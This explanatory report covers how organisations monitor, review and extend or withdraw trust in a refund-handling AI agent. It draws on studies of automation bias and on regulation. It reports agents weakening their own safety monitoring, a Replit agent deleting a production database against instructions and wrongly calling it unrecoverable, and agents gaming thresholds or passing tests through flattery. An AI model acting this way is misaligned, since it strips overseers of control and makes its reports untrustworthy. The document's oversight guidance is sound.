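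In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy halfway through an order and then asked to confirm the order anyway. A judge can see the danger only by comparing the new message with what is already in the cart. The check missed problems that depend on several turns of a conversation most often. The judge did better on faults visible in a single reply, such as a made-up statistic or an answer in the wrong language. The exact shares are rough because the conversations were generated tests, not customer traffic, and Zhang and colleagues sorted the judge's notes by keyword, but the connection between the judge and the alarm was clearly missing.

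No statistical correction would have helped. A check that never flags a bad decision has a true-positive rate of zero, so the Rogan–Gladen formula can't recover the true error rate from its results. A drill would have exposed the fault. Each month, the refund shop could run a series of wrong decisions through a test account and see whether a person is alerted. A CUSUM chart that starts from zero with a threshold of 9.21 needs 14 wrong decisions in a row to raise an alarm, so a single planted mistake would not be enough. The shop should exclude these test decisions from its error rate.

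Agents can also interfere with monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 report that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. The refund agent should therefore have no permission to edit the log, the sampling rule or the alarm threshold. The shop also needs an alarm for missing data, because a chart that has stopped receiving audits stays flat, as it would if nothing were wrong.

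## How people come to rely on an agent, and when they check it

Alarms and deferral work only if someone reads the cases they flag, but people tend to check less the longer an agent performs well. This can be sensible, because a more accurate agent needs less checking, but people risk cutting back further than the agent's record justifies.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do. A reviewer may distrust the refund agent but approve its decisions because 200 more are waiting, or trust it but check everything because the shop's rules require it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand fully. This applies to refund reviewers, who can't work out in advance how a model will handle every request.

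Lee and See consider trust appropriate when it matches what the system can do. They call this match calibration, which here describes a person's trust, not an agent's stated confidence. Trust should also change noticeably when the system's capability changes, and it should be specific to a function and a time. For example, a reviewer with specific trust would rely on a refund agent's decisions about missing parcels, which are wrong 1% of the time, but check its decisions about bundle returns, which are wrong 30% of the time. The reviewer would check both more closely in the week after a model update.

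Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measure them under the names undercorrection and overcorrection:

- over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs
- under-reliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches an agent's mistakes. A reviewer who approves 97% of decisions is doing well if the other 3% are exactly the wrong ones.

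Under-reliance matters more as the agent improves. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong refund decisions and mistakenly reverse 1% of right ones. If the agent gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, reviewing every decision removes 30 mistakes and adds about ten. If the agent gets only ten wrong, review removes six mistakes and still adds about ten, so the shop spends $4,000 a day on review and ends up with about four more mistakes than it would have without it.

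### Why checking declines

Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before language models existed. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skills they need for it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes findings that people watching for signals miss more of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, and that operators check a system less as its failure rate falls.

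A refund reviewer sees about one mistake in every ten decisions when the agent is 90% accurate. At 99%, the reviewer sees about one in every hundred, and so gets less practice at recognising mistakes and less reward for looking. A run of good results is also weaker evidence than it feels, since fifty right decisions in a row are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. A reviewer who has stopped checking won't find the mistakes that would give them a reason to start again.

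### Experiments with planted errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of people supervising an agent, though the company has a product to promote. In the study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

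The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automated check stops safe ones.

Programmers did better in a smaller laboratory study, but they were usually confident in their code even when it still had a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4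 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

How often people catch an error depends heavily on what kind it is. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures, labelled as AI-generated, against tables from company reports. The workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers, about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, and 31% of numbers that broke the task's own rules. Refund reviewers would probably also find a mistyped amount much more easily than a misapplied bundle policy, which accounts for most of the agent's mistakes. The size of the error also matters. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted two-point errors and 55% of four-point ones.

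People also miss errors in human work, so not all of this is over-reliance on AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a research paper.

Two medical studies show more directly how wrong advice affects people. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 2025 with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those with error-free advice. Part of that difference may come from receiving less correct advice rather than from being misled, since no group worked without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*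 reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy below it.

Evidence that a run of good results causes over-reliance is weaker. Beck and colleagues showed half their workers three correct figures first and the other half three wrong ones, and this didn't change how they treated the next seven, though three may be too few to matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI system, followed by 40 of which 12 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while the least experienced rated 80% and 20% correctly. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show whether those suggestions caused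 the later mistakes.

Doctors don't always follow an AI's assessment, either. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show how they would have handled a wrong assessment.

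### How people supervise agents at work

Experienced users of coding agents approve fewer individual actions than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

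That is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so users who stop approving each action will interrupt more even if they aren't paying more attention. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may just have taken a while to change the setting. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most importantly, a count of interruptions doesn't include the mistakes that nobody interrupted. *SWE-chat* (2026), which uses separate logs of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but more often objected after the agent had finished. Much of their supervision therefore comes too late to prevent an action that can't be undone, such as a payment.

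Anthropic later reported that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users approve requests without checking them, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the difference suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

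Review also changes when people have more work to check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose 2.09-fold, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Meanwhile:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
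|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes tripled, and roughly nine times as many went without human review. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and most of the extra approvals had no comment.

The steady reversal rate is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, as He and colleagues conclude, but it is a poor measure of how good the remaining review was. A company reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. The AI-written code may also have been good, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. To find out how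 well the review worked, the company would have to plant defects or closely examine a random sample of approved changes.

The decline in comments extends to other organisations and to code written without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes made with AI and to 46% on other changes. One likely reason is that reviewers have more code to review. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

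### What imperfect review leaves behind

Suppose the refund agent makes 70 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. It defers the 250 requests where its confidence is lowest to reviewers, including 55 of the mistakes, and decides the other 750 alone, making 15 mistakes. The reviewers see the agent's proposed decision on each deferred request and never reverse a correct one.

| Share of errors the reviewers catch | Wrong decisions left | Error rate | Daily cost |
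|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 1.5% | $1,750 |
| 60% | 37 | 3.7% | $2,850 |
| 30% | 53.5 | 5.4% | $3,675 |
| No review | 70 | 7.0% | $3,500 |

When reviewers catch 60% of errors, the error rate is more than twice what the shop would expect from perfect reviewers. Review costs more than it saves when they catch less than about 36%, so if their attention drops and they catch only 30%, the shop would save money by dismissing them.

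The manager could easily misread this decline. When reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they reject 33 of the 250 proposals, or 13%. When they catch 30%, they reject about 7%. The manager would see the same rate if reviewers still caught 60% and the agent had halved its mistakes.

### Measuring and restoring attention

Testers can distinguish between these two explanations by planting errors. In what Hsu and colleagues call habituation testing, the tester puts a materially wrong but harmless proposal in the reviewer's queue, and software blocks the action if the reviewer approves it. They would combine this with other evidence, such as how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Five planted errors a day would cost the refund shop $20 in review time, and after 20 days the shop would know the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The planted errors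 have to be as hard to catch as real ones, because a test that used only typos would show a catch rate near 80% even if reviewers missed most policy errors.

Planted errors may also make people more attentive, but this is less clear. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the rise. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it is a reason to spread planted errors through the day.

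There is better evidence for showing reviewers how likely each output is to be right. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Because this group saw both cues, the trial can't show how much each one helped. A green light on a wrong refund decision might also make a reviewer less likely to check it.

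If reviewers catch 60% of errors, a review saves money only when the chance of a mistake is above 13%, compared with 8% for perfect reviewers. In the example, 150 of the deferred requests have a 10% chance of being wrong and the other 100 have a 40% chance. Reviewing only the 100 riskier requests lowers the daily cost from $2,850 to $2,700. Reviewers may also catch a larger share of errors when they have fewer cases and more of those cases are wrong. If their catch rate rose to 80%, the cost would fall to $2,300. The amount of review needed can differ even between systems with nearly equal accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two such systems, one of which needed people to review 39.2% of cases to reach a reliability target and the other 29.6%.

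A well-chosen partial check can catch a disproportionately large share of errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for errors planted in drafts based on company accounts. It caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. It did well with few lookups because it tended to check a suspicious line first. The experiment involved no people, but a person reviewing refunds with little time could also start with the amount on any discounted order.

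Bonuses seem less promising. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers an extra £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and accuracy didn't improve. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been trying their best.

### Explanations and easier checking

An agent's account of its own work can persuade people without helping them find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Among three designs, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of that process. The best design summarized what the task required and whether the agent had met each requirement.

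The researchers then built an interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old interface. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence suggests that how sure users feel is a poor measure of such tools. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in medicine, where explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check.

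The refund shop should therefore give reviewers facts they can check instead of the agent's argument. The review screen could show the price paid, the delivery date and the relevant policy clause, taken directly from the shop's records. A reviewer could then quickly see that the agent had refunded $60 on a jacket that cost $45.

The effort of rejecting a decision also affects how many errors reviewers catch. When Beck and colleagues required workers to supply the right figure for anything they marked as wrong, the workers let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy didn't fall. Whether the shop should require corrections depends on which mistake is more common. If reviewers are missing too many errors, a single click should be enough to reject a decision, and someone else can work out the right refund.

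## How organisations decide to extend, restrict or withdraw trust

The refund shop must decide what its agent may do, using evidence from audits, alarms and reviews. This works best as a cycle in which the shop sets requirements, approves a limited use, expands that use if the evidence supports it, re-examines it when something changes, and restricts or withdraws the agent when it crosses a limit.

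| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set requirements | The manager responsible for refunds, with finance | The cost of each kind of mistake and the error rate of staff | Nobody defines a failure until after the first one |
| Approve a limited use | The same manager, advised by someone who didn't build the agent | A trial without effect on customers | The builders grade their own work |
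| Widen the use | The same people | Results on the requests about to be added | Good results on easy requests stand in for evidence on hard ones |
| Re-examine | The team that runs the agent | A retest | The team thinks the change is too small to test |
| Restrict or withdraw | Any shift supervisor | An alarm, too many mistakes or one serious error | Too few staff remain to take over |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, makes leaders responsible for choosing the permitted uses and the rules for escalating problems, and product teams responsible for testing, phased rollout and monitoring.

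More people should be able to stop the agent than restart it. If the agent decides every request, a needless stop costs the shop up to $4,000 a day in staff time, while a fault that makes every decision wrong costs $50,000. Commercial pressure tends to favour keeping agents running. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, cites research by the consultancy Gartner in which 91% of contact-centre leaders felt under pressure to deploy AI, up from 77% in 2025.

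### Choosing the first limit

Dayos, a business automation company, set limits for its own IT support agent by asking three questions about each kind of request: how bad a mistake would be, whether Dayos could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. According to IMDA, the agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It proposes fixes for another 30%, which an engineer must approve, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

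Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. Calling them fully reversible seems optimistic, because although Dayos can revoke access that the agent gave to the wrong person, that person may already have read confidential files.

The refund shop can start with the size of the refund, because mistakes on small refunds cost less. In this breakdown, a wrong decision still costs $50 on average across all requests:

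| Size of refund | Requests a day | Average cost of a wrong decision | Error rate above which review saves money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $50 | 600 | $15 | 27% |
| $50 to $200 | 350 | $60 | 6.7% |
| Above $200 | 50 | $400 | 1% |

The shop wouldn't tolerate 27% wrong decisions even on small refunds, because customers would leave. It requires at most 5% on these refunds and sets the agent's first limit at $50. The payment software should enforce the limit, because the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt. IMDA likewise recommends using access controls rather than prompts wherever possible.

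### A trial without effect on customers

Before the agent's decisions take effect, the shop can run it in shadow mode. Staff decide every request as usual, and the agent decides the same requests. Neither sees the other's decision, and a dummy payment tool records what the agent would have paid.

Suppose the trial lasts ten days and covers 6,000 requests below $50. Staff and the agent disagree on 420 of them. A second person reviews these and finds that the agent was wrong in 180 cases and staff in 240. Staff and the agent can also make the same mistake, so the reviewer checks 300 of the 5,580 requests on which they agreed and finds three wrong decisions, or 1%. That suggests about 56 shared mistakes in total, which puts the error rate at (180 + 56)/6,000, or 3.9%, for the agent and 4.9% for staff. A shop that counted every disagreement as the agent's mistake would have put the agent's error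 rate at 7%.

However, because the check covered only 300 cases and found three mistakes, the true share of shared mistakes could be as high as 2.9%. That would bring the agent's error rate to 5.7%, which is more than the requirement allows. If the second person checks 1,200 of the agreed cases and again finds 1% wrong, the upper estimate of the agent's error rate falls to 4.6%, and the manager can approve the first stage.

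In a shadow trial, the agent never has to deal with a payment that goes through without a confirmation, or with a customer who lies in answer to its questions. Customers also can't learn which stories it accepts. The shop should test the payment problems separately and watch for the other problems once the agent is live.

### An error budget

The agent now decides 600 small refunds a day, and staff handle the other 400. The shop gives it an error budget, which is the number of failures allowed in a period. Google popularised the idea for running online services. The agent makes 18,000 decisions in 30 days, so a 5% budget allows 900 wrong decisions, which would cost $13,500.

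The shop's error budget allows the agent 900 wrong decisions, and at its usual error rate of 4%, the agent makes 720. The shop can use some of the remaining 180 to try out a change with a small share of customers. If the agent uses up the whole budget, the shop stops all changes except repairs and has staff approve the agent's decisions.

A bad update can quickly use up the budget of 900 mistakes. Suppose the agent has made 480 mistakes in the first 20 days when an update raises its error rate to 10%. It now makes 60 mistakes a day and will reach 900 in a week. The shop should therefore also react to how fast mistakes are accumulating, without waiting for the total to reach 900. It has to estimate that total from audits. With 50 audits of small refunds a day, the 30-day estimate is accurate to within about 200 mistakes.

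Serious errors need a separate budget of zero. Otherwise, an agent that revealed a customer's address could still be allowed 899 more failures. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their average score for the same reason.

The shop should count mistakes over the latest 30 days rather than by calendar month. If the count reset each month, an agent that failed badly on 30 January would have a clean record two days later.

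### Raising the limit

Good results on small refunds are weak evidence that the agent will handle larger ones well, since larger ones may include more discounted bundles. While the agent decides requests below $50, the shop can keep running it in shadow mode on requests between $50 and $200 and check 300 of those decisions.

The error rate there has to be below 6.7%. If the agent makes 12 mistakes in 300 decisions (4%), the upper bound on its true error rate is 6.4% at 95% confidence, so it passes. With 13 mistakes, the bound is 6.8% and it fails. Even an agent whose true error rate is 4% would pass only about 58% of the time. Checking 600 decisions and allowing 29 mistakes would raise that to 87% and cost another $1,200.

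Each increase in the agent's refund limit saves less than the one before. If staff make no mistakes, letting the agent decide the small refunds saves about $2,040 a day at a 4% error rate. Adding refunds of up to $200 saves another $560. Automating the 50 largest refunds could save at most $200 a day, and an error rate above 1% would cause a loss, so the shop should leave those to staff.

Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, introduced two coding agents in October 2025, at first only for its own employees, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. According to IMDA, GovTech used this phase to build central logging and test its safeguards, then began extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow. It also found that constant approval requests wore people down, so it let some commands run without approval inside an isolated environment. IMDA's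 account doesn't give a failure rate that would have stopped the expansion, so outsiders can't check whether the expansion depended on the results.

### When to test again

Like an assurance case, an approval should list the changes that end it. IMDA suggests four kinds of trigger: technical changes such as a new model, changes in the business, worse performance, and new legal requirements. For the refund shop, the list might be:

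| Trigger | Retest | Until the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Replay past requests, then run a shadow trial | Keep the old version |
| New refund policy | Replay past requests with corrected answers | Staff decide the affected requests |
| New tool or permission | Simulate its use, including timeouts | The agent works without it |
| Bundle returns above 10% of requests | Audit fresh bundle returns | Staff decide bundle returns |
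| Alarm about wrong decisions | Find the cause and test the repair | Return to the $50 limit |
| One serious error | Review the whole deployment | Stop the agent |

IMDA proposes matching the depth of each review to the risk, with a lighter review for a refined prompt than for a new model. That saves effort, but small edits can have large effects. For example, an instruction to keep replies short made Claude Code measurably worse. Replaying 500 past refund requests at 10 cents each costs the shop about $50, so it can afford to do this after every edit and save the longer trials for larger changes.

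The shop also needs to retest on fixed dates, because a provider may change a model without announcing it. If the provider retires the old version before the new one has passed the tests, staff have to take over the work.

### A tested way back to manual handling

The shop can withdraw the agent only if people can take over its work. If a refund decision takes ten minutes of staff time, one person can make 48 in an eight-hour day, so 1,000 requests a day require 21 people. Suppose the shop has cut that team to five since the agent began deciding refunds of up to $200. If the agent stops, the five can handle 240 requests a day, and the queue grows by 760 customers a day, reaching 3,800 after five days.

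Withdrawing only part of the agent's authority, by returning to the $50 limit, would also be too much for the staff, because it would leave them 400 requests a day, which takes nine people. Before raising the limit, the manager should work out how many people would be available to step in. They might come from other departments or an outside contractor, but they need to know the refund policy. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic working knowledge as agents take over, which makes it harder to keep a business going when the agents fail. If people decide a random sample of requests without seeing the agent's answers, they stay in practice and the shop can use their decisions to audit the agent.

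A second AI provider is not a complete backup, because several providers can fail on the same day. ITWeb's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026), an article issued by a telecoms company, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped responding on 3 September 2026. Claude was down for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two. A shop could leave about 125 refund requests waiting for three hours, but a company whose agent answers urgent calls could not leave callers waiting that long.

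A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds can run a drill to test whether the agent's off switch works. Staff stop the agent at noon on an ordinary day and check that no further payments leave, that they can see every unfinished request, and that they can tell which customers the agent has already paid. Without that last check, staff could refund some customers twice when they take over from the agent.

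### Restoring an agent after a problem

An alarm can stop even if the agent hasn't improved. An agent that the shop has suspended makes no mistakes because it makes no decisions. If bundle returns set off the alarm in January, it may stop in spring, when there are fewer of them, and start again the next January. An alarm can also stop by chance. An agent that still gets 4% of decisions wrong has a 23% chance of making no more than two mistakes in the next 100 audited decisions, which would look like a return to 2%.

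The shop should first find the cause. Suppose the agent had applied an old return deadline that someone left in its prompt. After removing the deadline, the shop should replay the 40 requests that the agent got wrong. It should also test the agent on new requests that nobody used in designing the repair, because a developer could fix all 40 by adding them to the prompt as examples, which would do little for the next customer. If the agent handles the new requests correctly, it can restart at the $50 limit and earn the higher one again.

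When an agent fails after passing its tests, passing them again isn't enough to restore trust. OpenAI had this problem in 2026, when a monitored internal rollout of a model built for long tasks revealed behaviour that the company's tests had missed (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*). OpenAI halted access, studied the failures, added tests based on them and restored limited access. Tests built from past incidents can miss new kinds of failure, so it made sense to restore access only in part.

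If the shop can't find the cause, it has no repair to test, so it should treat the agent as new and begin again with a shadow trial.

### What regulators require when a system changes

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring but not for ordinary refunds. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their life. Under Article 26, organisations using these systems must monitor them and suspend use if they have reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing performance data after a system is on the market. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes the provider planned for in the first assessment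 don't count as substantial.

Most of this doesn't apply yet. The requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a regulation that, according to the law firm Cooley, took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 15 and 26. Article 72 is in another chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which the postponed sections define.

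The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get changes approved in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that use AI. A plan should describe the intended changes and the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce the changes it covers without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), though other changes can still require one.

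The refund shop could use this method for routine changes, such as a new return deadline, by deciding beforehand which tests the agent must pass. The method would work less well for a new model from an outside provider, because the shop can't describe in advance how that model will differ and so can't fully assess the effects.

US banks have much less guidance on AI agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from a federal bank regulator, announced revised guidance on 17 April to replace a 2011 text. The guidance discusses how banks should validate and monitor statistical models, but it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. Until they do more, as American Banker notes, banks have to answer many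 of the questions about agents on their own. A bank could apply the same principles to a refund agent, but it would have to decide for itself which changes need validating.

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the May revision added the advice on reviewing changes. The framework is guidance for organisations and doesn't set a maximum error rate. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* lists the French, British and Spanish data-protection authorities among those that have commented on agents.

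Under both the European and FDA rules, an organisation benefits from planning its changes, whereas Singapore's guidance recommends a review whenever something relevant changes, planned or not. Singapore's approach suits the refund shop better because many of the changes that matter are outside the shop's control.

### How companies responded to failures

Companies often withdraw agents, at least temporarily. MarTech's *Bad AI customer agent bots are a growing brand risk* reports a survey by Sinch, which sells communications software, in which three out of four enterprises had rolled back an agent after deploying it. Stacker's *Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* (2026) gives the sample as 2,527 decision-makers, but its headline is wrong. The 74% is the share of companies that rolled back at least one agent, and those companies may still be running others.

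In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about bereavement discounts. The University of Sydney (2026) cites this as an early example of a lasting problem. When Moffatt brought a claim, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument, held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812 including interest and fees. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal didn't expect customers to check one part of the website against another.

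Before the case, an Air Canada employee had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Correcting one answer would not stop the chatbot from contradicting the policy elsewhere. The ruling settled who paid for the mistake in that case but didn't require any change to the system. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses bear the cost when chatbots invent policies.

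In July 2025, a coding agent run by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit was automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation addresses the cause well because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction, but it protects only Replit's customers. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes how another coding agent, Cursor, wiped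 a company's database in nine seconds the following April.

In 2026 the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that their subscription would change from 48 rolls for $66 to 24 rolls for $69.50. The 24 was a typing error, and the real change was a $3.50 increase for the same 48 rolls. When the customer questioned the price, the company's AI agent confirmed the incorrect terms. According to Mitchell, the company immediately shut the agent down, sent a correction and said it was still considering what role AI should play in customer support.

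CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* also reports a spokesperson's statement that the company had identified and corrected the root cause, but the statement doesn't make clear what the cause was. Correcting the email removes one false price, but the agent would still be unsafe if it accepts an email's contents without checking them against the current price list. The company could test this by planting false prices in a trial. Shutting the agent down was a sound first step because it protected other customers while the company investigated.

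Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a restriction fits the cause of a failure. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, one of which blocked checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents in which a senior executive proposed "controlled friction" for changes to critical systems. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. It says that only one incident involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, extra approvals might catch some bad changes, but the agent would keep drawing bad advice from the wiki until someone corrected it.

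### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Anyone can check whether an agent has met a fixed threshold. If the shop's rule allows 12 mistakes in 300 and the agent makes 13 in the test, the manager can't claim it passed. A written threshold also commits people before they know what they will have to give up to honour it. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety policy. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in the policy to pausing development if a model reached that level, and that it paused some of its training for two weeks.

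In the same episode, OpenAI considered its rules outdated and was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new rules may be better, but the weakness of self-imposed limits is that an organisation can loosen them just when they become burdensome.

Teams can also meet a threshold without improving the agent, by making it defer more requests, leaving disputed cases out of the count, or retesting until it passes. An agent with a true error rate of 6.7% has about a 4% chance of passing the shop's 300-case test. If the team can try ten times with new samples, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 30%. A limit on the agent's authority can also distort its decisions. If developers reward the agent for closing cases without help, it may offer $49 on a valid $60 claim to stay within its limit.

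False assurance is harder to prevent. All 900 mistakes the shop allows could fall on one kind of request while the overall rate stayed below 5%. A threshold also misses failures that nobody measures, as OpenAI found when a flattering version of GPT-4o passed the company's tests. And an agent that makes 12 mistakes is almost the same as one that makes 13, but only the first gets more authority.

These are good reasons not to rely on thresholds alone, but judgement alone would be worse, because the people judging the agent are often under pressure to keep it running. The shop can have someone outside the team choose the test cases and count the mistakes, allow each version one attempt at the test, and apply any change in the threshold only to later versions. It can also let managers hold back an agent that has passed every test, but not extend trust to one that has failed. But if the manager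 leaves the limit at $50 for another month because something about the agent seems wrong, the shop gives up about $17,000 in savings.
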